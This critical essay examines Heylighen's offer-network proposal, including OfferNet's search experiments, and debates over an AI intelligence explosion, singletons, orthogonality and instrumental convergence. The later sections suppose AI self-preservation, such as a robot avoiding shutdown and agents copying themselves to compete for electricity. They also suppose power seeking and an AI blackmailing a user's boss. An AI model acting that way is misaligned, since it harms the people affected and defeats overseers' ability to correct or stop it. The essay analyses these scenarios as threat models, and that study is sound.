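Heylighen claims that an offer network could reduce poverty, inequality and waste, and make the economy more resilient. He argues that people can accumulate money without limit, that those who have more find it easier to get still more, and that markets don't meet the needs of people who can't pay. An offer network would have no money to accumulate, and it would record people's needs whether or not they could pay.

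He also wants the network to account for a deal's effects on outsiders. If a landowner sells a farm to a factory that outbids a school, the buyer and seller may both be happy while the neighbours are worse off. In an offer network, agents whose actions harm others would lose reputation and find it harder to get what they want.

These claims are about a system that doesn't exist, and Heylighen presents no data from a trial. He expected that building the system could take decades and that money would keep circulating within the network for some time. The claim about waste seems the most plausible, because a better search could find uses for things people now throw away even if nothing else about the economy changed, whereas reducing poverty and inequality depends on much more than matching offers with needs.

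### Could it do what prices do?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices condense knowledge scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without knowing whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. An offer network without prices has to pass on this information in some other way.

Others on the mailing list raised related doubts. Shann Turnbull, who works on alternative currencies, cited a Bank of England research paper on electronic barter, which concluded that money would survive even if computers made barter easy, because trading with money requires less information. Weinbaum liked the idea of a peer-to-peer economy but thought that Goertzel's examples, such as a hamburger or an hour of programming, were too simple to show the difficulty. He couldn't see how an offer network would produce silicon chips, build a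 motorway or run a laboratory developing an Ebola vaccine. Such projects involve budgets, risk, long-term planning and the coordination of up to tens of thousands of agents.

Heylighen answers that price is too coarse to reflect how goods differ in beauty, sustainability and social effects, and that some valuable things, such as friendship, have no price. He is right, but this doesn't answer Weinbaum, because a price can be a poor measure of what matters and still be a very good way to coordinate the production of chips.

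In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that no physically possible computer could work with a complete measure of value for the real world, because the number of possible outcomes explodes as variables interact. An offer network that tried to find the best trades for everyone would face the same problem. It could instead look for trades that are good enough, but markets do that too, and it would still be unclear which does it better.

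### Lying, cheating and having nothing to offer

People might also exaggerate their needs. If a program ranks demands by importance, everyone has a reason to call theirs urgent, and Goertzel's sum of weights rewards them for doing so.

Some matching methods reduce the incentive to lie about preferences. In *top trading cycles*, everyone owns one item and points to the item they like best. When the choices form a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest point again. Nobody can do better by lying, and the method uses only rankings, so it doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel. *Barter Exchange via Friends' Friends* (2020) extends this kind of matching to a market that grows as members invite people they know. Members might otherwise avoid inviting others, since a newcomer may want the same item as they do. But the guarantee that lying doesn't help comes from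 a setting where each person has one item, and it doesn't automatically carry over to bundles of goods and services. The method also isn't designed to maximise the number of people who get to trade.

Then someone has to enforce delivery. If A repairs C's bicycle but C never looks after B's children, B has no reason to teach A, and A has worked for nothing. Heylighen relies on reputation, which keeps people honest in small communities and has worked well in online marketplaces. A blockchain can automate a swap of tokens, but it can't make C look after the children, and transferring a token for a car doesn't by itself transfer legal ownership.

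Reputation would also have some of the features that Heylighen dislikes in money. He would calculate it by weighting the ratings each agent gives by that agent's own reputation. People with a high score would get more of what they want and have more influence over everyone else's score. Like money, reputation would be a single number that people can accumulate, with an advantage for those who already have a lot of it. Unlike money, people can't easily sell it or leave it to their children, and they can lose it by behaving badly.

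For people with little to offer, like E before F came along, Heylighen proposes a "universal basic offer" of food, shelter, medical care and education. At first, governments would tax people and buy these things for the network to give away. Later, those with more than they need would provide services instead. A building firm, for example, might build some social housing for free. He hopes they would eventually do this voluntarily.

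This could help poor people a great deal, but so could giving them money from the same taxes. Heylighen prefers goods because recipients could spend money on drugs, alcohol or guns. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a basic need, which takes some choice away from the people the system is meant to help.

### The workshop and OfferNet

The institute held a one-day workshop on offer networks at the VUB on 4 December 2015. The Global Brain Institute's *Workshop on Offer Networks and Sharing Economy* (2015) lists talks by Heylighen, Goertzel, Last, Veitas and Jean-François Noubel, who was to speak about a decentralised Internet, and a closing discussion of how to collaborate on building an offer network. Heylighen's and Goertzel's groups planned small joint experiments, limited to one area but open to any kind of offer. No results from these experiments seem to be public.

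A software project called OfferNet followed. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (17 November 2018) presents it as a continuation of the work summarised at the workshop. SingularityNET is a marketplace for AI services that Goertzel co-founded. OfferNet appears to be the system that Veitas used in his thesis.

SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)* describes a network with three kinds of nodes. *Agents* know other agents and own *works*, which are exchanges they are willing to make. Each work demands one *item* and offers another. Each item has a number between 0 and 1, and the similarity of two items is 1 minus the difference between their numbers, so items at 0.80 and 0.75 have a similarity of 0.95. The program links similar items and searches for loops, and agents can choose how close a match they require.

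The main experiment compared a *centralised* search, which has access to the whole network, with a *decentralised* search, in which each agent explores only its own surroundings, up to a set number of steps. According to SingularityNET's *Experiment #1*, the researchers hid a chain of matching items among randomly chosen agents and added one agent whose offer closed the chain into a loop. They then ran both searches on the same network. They analysed 1,554 simulations, and the published comparison of network sizes covered networks of 50 to 800 agents.

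Centralised search took longer as the number of agents grew, while decentralised search depended more on how the agents were connected. In randomly connected networks, decentralised search often missed the loop unless it could search very deep. In "small-world" networks, where at most about ten steps separated any two agents, it always found the loop if it could search that far. It was marginally faster than centralised search when there were few links between items, but slower once there were more than roughly a million.

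The researchers concluded that centralised search isn't feasible for large networks. This may be true, but their experiment doesn't show it. They wanted a system for millions of nodes but tested 800 agents, and centralised search was faster at the high end of the range they tested. However, they measured decentralised search by adding up the time used by all the agents. If the agents worked in parallel, the wait could be much shorter.

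A bigger limitation is that each simulation tested only whether the program could find one hidden loop. The experiment didn't test whether it could choose among many overlapping loops, which is the NP-hard part of the problem, or whether anyone would keep their side of a deal. SingularityNET had not yet implemented a way to carry out exchanges, and a second experiment, in which searches would learn from the traces of earlier ones, was still to come.

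The plans left room for money. SingularityNET's *Implementation* describes offer networks as a broader category that includes payment, since "I will pay you ten tokens" is one kind of offer. A network that allows payment is probably the most workable version, although most people might then choose to pay. The laboratory notebook describes the tests as small-scale and is labelled version 0.1. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the code.

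### Real users and AI agents

No offer network appears to have run with real users. Turnbull compared the idea to local exchange trading schemes, which exist in hundreds of places, but their members usually earn and spend local credits, which are a kind of money. Kidney exchange is the best evidence that loops of exchange can work without money. But it has advantages that the kind of offer network Heylighen wanted would lack: a central organiser, hospitals that enforce the deal, and a single kind of good that most countries forbid people to sell.

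In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulated AI agents learn to trade goods in an environment that the researchers deliberately designed without money. The researchers also assumed that agreed exchanges take place without theft, so the results can't show how such agreements would be enforced.

In a 2025 master's thesis from Delft, *Algorithms for the Sharing Economy*, Hellinga modelled moneyless sharing among connected agents and gave markets run by AI agents as one application. The simulations included agents that followed different strategies, forgot past exchanges, misreported how much they shared or pretended to be several agents. Decentralised exchange could reach stable and desirable outcomes, but these depended on how much information the agents had, how strategically they behaved and how varied they were. Hellinga studied sharing in general,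 and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested an offer network on AI agents.

Software agents could describe offers in detail and negotiate over thousands of them, which would remove much of the tedium of barter. But they can make tiny payments just as easily, so avoiding money may make even less sense for them than for people.

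## Why did the institute expect a network and not a single superintelligent machine?

The institute expected a network mainly because Heylighen thinks that intelligence depends on knowledge of the world, and that billions of people and machines acting in the world learn much more about it than one program can by improving itself. This seems right about a program cut off from the world. But a single company can connect its AI to laboratories, customers and the Internet, so the argument doesn't settle who ends up in charge.

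The opposing view starts from an *intelligence explosion*, in which a program becomes good enough at programming to improve itself, the improved version makes further improvements faster, and the program soon becomes far more intelligent than any human. The program, or whoever controls it, might then form a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. One route was a decisive lead in AI, which the leader could use to stop others from catching up.

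### A brain in a vat

Heylighen's 2012 article *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on constantly sensing and acting on the world, so a program cut off from the world would run out of things to learn.

Suppose a program is being used to design a longer-lasting battery. It can rewrite its own code to analyze the published data faster. But if the data don't show which design lasts longest, someone has to build the batteries and test them. A thousand charging cycles of four hours each take about 167 days, however fast the program runs. It could test many batteries at once, but it would need a laboratory.

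This limits how quickly a program could get ahead. It doesn't show that the laboratory, the program and the people running the tests must belong to different owners.

Heylighen (2013) described what the network might become in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, a paper best known as "Return to Eden" and published in a 2014 book. He forecast that within a few decades the global brain would have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available anywhere, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He saw the main dangers on the way as failures that cascade through a tightly connected world, ideas that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive lifestyle, and a conservative backlash.

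*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a comment on a chapter about the global brain in the same book, accepts that a benevolent global brain is plausible but objects that the chapter gives no strong argument that it is likely. Individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant first. Heylighen's forecast is open to the same objection, because a network that would eventually surpass any single machine might still develop too late.

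### AI inside the network

Others connected with the institute gave powerful AI a larger role. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) described a scenario the institute was exploring, in which early AGI systems interact with people and more specialised programs, and the network as a whole becomes superintelligent.

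The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubted that such a mixture of humans and machines could last. He argued that human brains use very little of the computing power their matter could provide, so a mixed system must either limit its machines or become almost entirely machine, with humans doing perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel answered that humans haven't made ants obsolete. This isn't very reassuring, since ants have no say in what humans build, and people who did so little of the thinking would hardly direct the global brain, even if they were still part of it.

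In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), Weinbaum and Veitas questioned the usual definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition assumes an agent that already has a goal and is separate from its environment. They wanted to explain how these things arise. For example, two agents might meet without knowing each other's goals and form new ones as they interact. They called the process in which agents, goals and problems take shape together *open-ended intelligence*. A machine that pursued one permanent goal would have only a limited kind of intelligence in this sense.

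People do develop like this. But a machine could be limited in this sense and still be very good at achieving its goals. Open-endedness isn't obviously safer either. Goertzel expected superintelligent systems to abandon their original goals as they modified themselves, and a system that can abandon a foolish goal can also abandon a concern for people. *Cognitive Development of the Web* treats the continuing expansion of intelligence as the basic value for judging the web's future, and intelligence could presumably expand while people did badly.

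### Usefulness and the will to survive

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Heylighen argued in more detail that AI based on language models has no reason to dominate or exterminate humanity.

Heylighen contrasts language models with living things. An organism must constantly rebuild itself or die, so natural selection favoured organisms with a drive to survive, gather resources and beat their rivals. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the power. Developers and users select it for usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be too submissive, not too domineering. He worries more about chatbots that agree with people's delusions.

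However, fears about AI don't usually rest on a biological drive. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals lead to seeking power, resources and self-preservation, because these help with almost anything. A delivery robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't deliver anything once it is off.

Heylighen gives a similar example. An AI trying to help a user who is about to lose their job might look for incriminating information and blackmail the user's boss, even though it would gain nothing for itself. He thinks developers can prevent obvious wrongs like this with guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse unethical actions. He may be right, but then people would be safe because of the guardrails rather than because the AI lacks a survival drive.

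Heylighen also seemed to hold a different view in 2016. In his paper on matching offers and demands, he wrote that designers could program artificial agents to serve them, but that the agents would be unlikely to last long in a complex environment without some "survival instinct".

The two views are compatible if what matters is who looks after the agent. Staff at a data centre keep a language model running, so it needs no such instinct. The 2016 remark would then apply to agents that have to keep themselves running. This fits Heylighen's warning at the end of the 2026 paper that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, and could compete with us for electricity.

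But these cases are hard to separate. A shop owner who wants an agent to run an online shop for a year without supervision will prefer one that restarts after a crash, keeps backups and makes sure the hosting bill gets paid. Selection for usefulness would then produce something like a survival instinct, even if the agent never copies itself.

### Knowing values and having them

Heylighen next argues that nothing can be intelligent without values, because values determine what deserves attention. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of working out which of the countless possible consequences of an action matter. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives

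$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer that draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ possible versions. No computer could examine them all.

Animals cope because evolution gave them senses and feelings that pick out food and danger. Language models cope by predicting plausible continuations of human-written text, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose goal is making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Heylighen replies that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step.

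He concludes that the *orthogonality thesis* doesn't apply to language models. The thesis is Bostrom's claim that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. Weinbaum had rejected it in 2015, telling Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other".

Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but it can do this without goodwill. A con artist relies on knowing what victims hope for and fear. Similarly, a language model could learn what people value, because that helps it predict what they write, and still give those values little weight when it acts. Examples of AI systems with decent values also wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because it is a claim about what is possible.

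Heylighen's own account suggests that learning from human text isn't enough. He thinks AI also needs guardrails against people who want help making a bomb or writing a blackmail note, and he concedes that users may find ways around them.

His more modest conclusion is that the real problem is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned, which implies that knowing those values is not enough to make a model act on them.

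### Does a search for power have to be perfect?

Heylighen argues from the frame problem that a machine with one overriding goal couldn't take over the world. If it ignored every value except making paperclips, it would lose the filter that keeps its search manageable. A broad goal such as "eliminate all obstacles" would make the search even harder. The machine would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots and software bugs, then the ways to deal with each, and then how those measures interact, since replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but makes rust a problem.

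An agent that wants power only needs a plan that is good enough, even though nobody could eliminate every obstacle. People have seized control of countries without first planning for obstacles such as termites.

Heylighen illustrates the difference with chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game using only the rules and the results of games against itself. Its only goal was to win. It examined a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves, yet it beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It also learned to protect its queen, which is an instrumental goal because the queen matters only as a means of winning.

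How hard it is to find a good plan depends on the share of plans that work, not on the total number. Suppose 1% of the plans that an agent considers plausible would really get it more money or computing power. If it looks at 100 of them at random, the chance that at least one would work is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 500 plans, the chance is over 99%. The agent still has to recognise the good plan and carry it out, but it makes no difference whether there are a million other plans or $10^{2000}$.

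Heylighen could fairly answer that the world is much messier than chess, and that the agent needs a learned sense of relevance to come up with plausible plans. But he says language models already have such a sense, and developers can train them further to pursue particular goals. Heylighen also warns that strong pressure to maximise a single measure leads to *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure and fails to serve its purpose. So he accepts that imperfect maximisers can do harm, and his argument rules out only a perfect one, which hardly anyone expected.

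### Does self-improvement run out?

Heylighen finally returns to the brain in a vat. He accepts that more computing power greatly helps with well-defined problems such as coding and proving theorems. But he argues that most important decisions concern societies, markets or ecosystems, where reliable data are scarce and more reasoning soon stops helping, and that AI has already absorbed most of what humans have written. He cites two early case studies in which AI agents did worse than humans at open-ended research. He therefore expects self-improvement to have diminishing returns, and further growth to come from people and AI learning about the world together.

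Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely, but they still allow one developer to get a long way ahead. In a very simple model, capability $I$ starts at 1 and grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^k$$

with time in years. If $k = 1$, doubling a system's capability doubles its speed of progress, and capability grows about 22,000-fold in ten years. If $k = 0.5$, returns diminish, because doubling capability raises the speed by only 41%. Capability then grows 36-fold in ten years. A rival that can't use its own AI to speed up its research, and so gains a constant 1 a year, reaches only 11. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that a developer could pull well ahead without an explosion.

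Heylighen also accepts that there are early signs that AI can make its own underlying software more efficient. He compares this to the gains from faster processors, and thinks that no amount of such improvement can teach a program much about the world beyond the data it already has.

An AI company, however, is not a brain in a vat, because its progress comes from researchers, AI systems and data centres working together. This fits the institute's definition of distributed intelligence, although one company runs it all.

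### Is a distributed system under nobody's control?

People around the institute often treated "distributed" as if it implied "controlled by no one". The organisers of the 2001 workshop claimed that nobody controls the network, as did Heylighen in his description of it in P2P Foundation's *Global Brain*. Comparing the network with living things encourages this view. In his introduction to the institute's 2017 special issue, Heylighen points out that the brain has no central controller, only neurons that constantly adjust to one another. In *The Global Superorganism*, he also describes most processes in living things as decentralised.

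A system that spreads its work across many computers can still be controlled by one organization. A Google search runs on many computers, for example, but Google decides how to rank the results.

Michael Peters made a related objection in *Wiring the global brain*, his 2019 editorial on who owns the undersea cables. He drew on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who divides a communication system into content, code and physical infrastructure, each of which can be free or controlled. Wikipedia's content is free, but it reaches readers through cables and servers that somebody owns. According to figures Peters quotes, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held close to 65% of the cloud storage market. Large content providers used over half of all international bandwidth, and the research firm TeleGeography projected that their share could pass 80% by 2027. These shares may have changed in the seven years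 since, but they were already high enough to make "controlled by no one" a poor description.

In an interview with Goertzel for *H+ Magazine*, Heylighen called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain, because outsiders can't tell whether a company ranks some results higher for its own benefit. He still expected the global brain to increase people's freedom, because it would offer a ranked list of options and they could take the first suggestion or explore further. Goertzel suspected that people would feel just as free while a well-organised system steered them without their noticing. Whoever controls the ranking could do much of that steering.

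### Would the global brain be a singleton?

A network may also be a singleton. Bostrom says that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could even arise without a government, if everyone adopted the same moral code and favored others who followed it. Once enough people had adopted the code, it would be in everyone else's interest to do the same.

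Heylighen's plan for a universal matching platform looks a lot like this, because it would reward people for a good reputation. He expected the Internet's main applications to merge into "a single, universal system" that would coordinate whatever people and machines do anywhere on Earth. He hoped it would eventually solve global warming, poverty and conflict. According to Bostrom, the one ability all singletons share is solving global coordination problems.

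Today's global brain is not a singleton, because states still fight wars and set their own taxes. A matching platform wouldn't be one either if it only helped people find each other, much as the Internet's protocols carry messages without deciding what people do. But a system that could end wars would have to stop governments from starting them, which requires the kind of control in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If the institute's most optimistic forecast came true, the result would probably be a singleton spread over a network.

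That would also bring the risks of a singleton. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, others can overtake it, take in the people who leave, or show that something else works better. Bostrom points out that these protections disappear if a single system covers the whole world and goes wrong. A good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies, but a network that has removed most of the friction between its parts may have little variety left.
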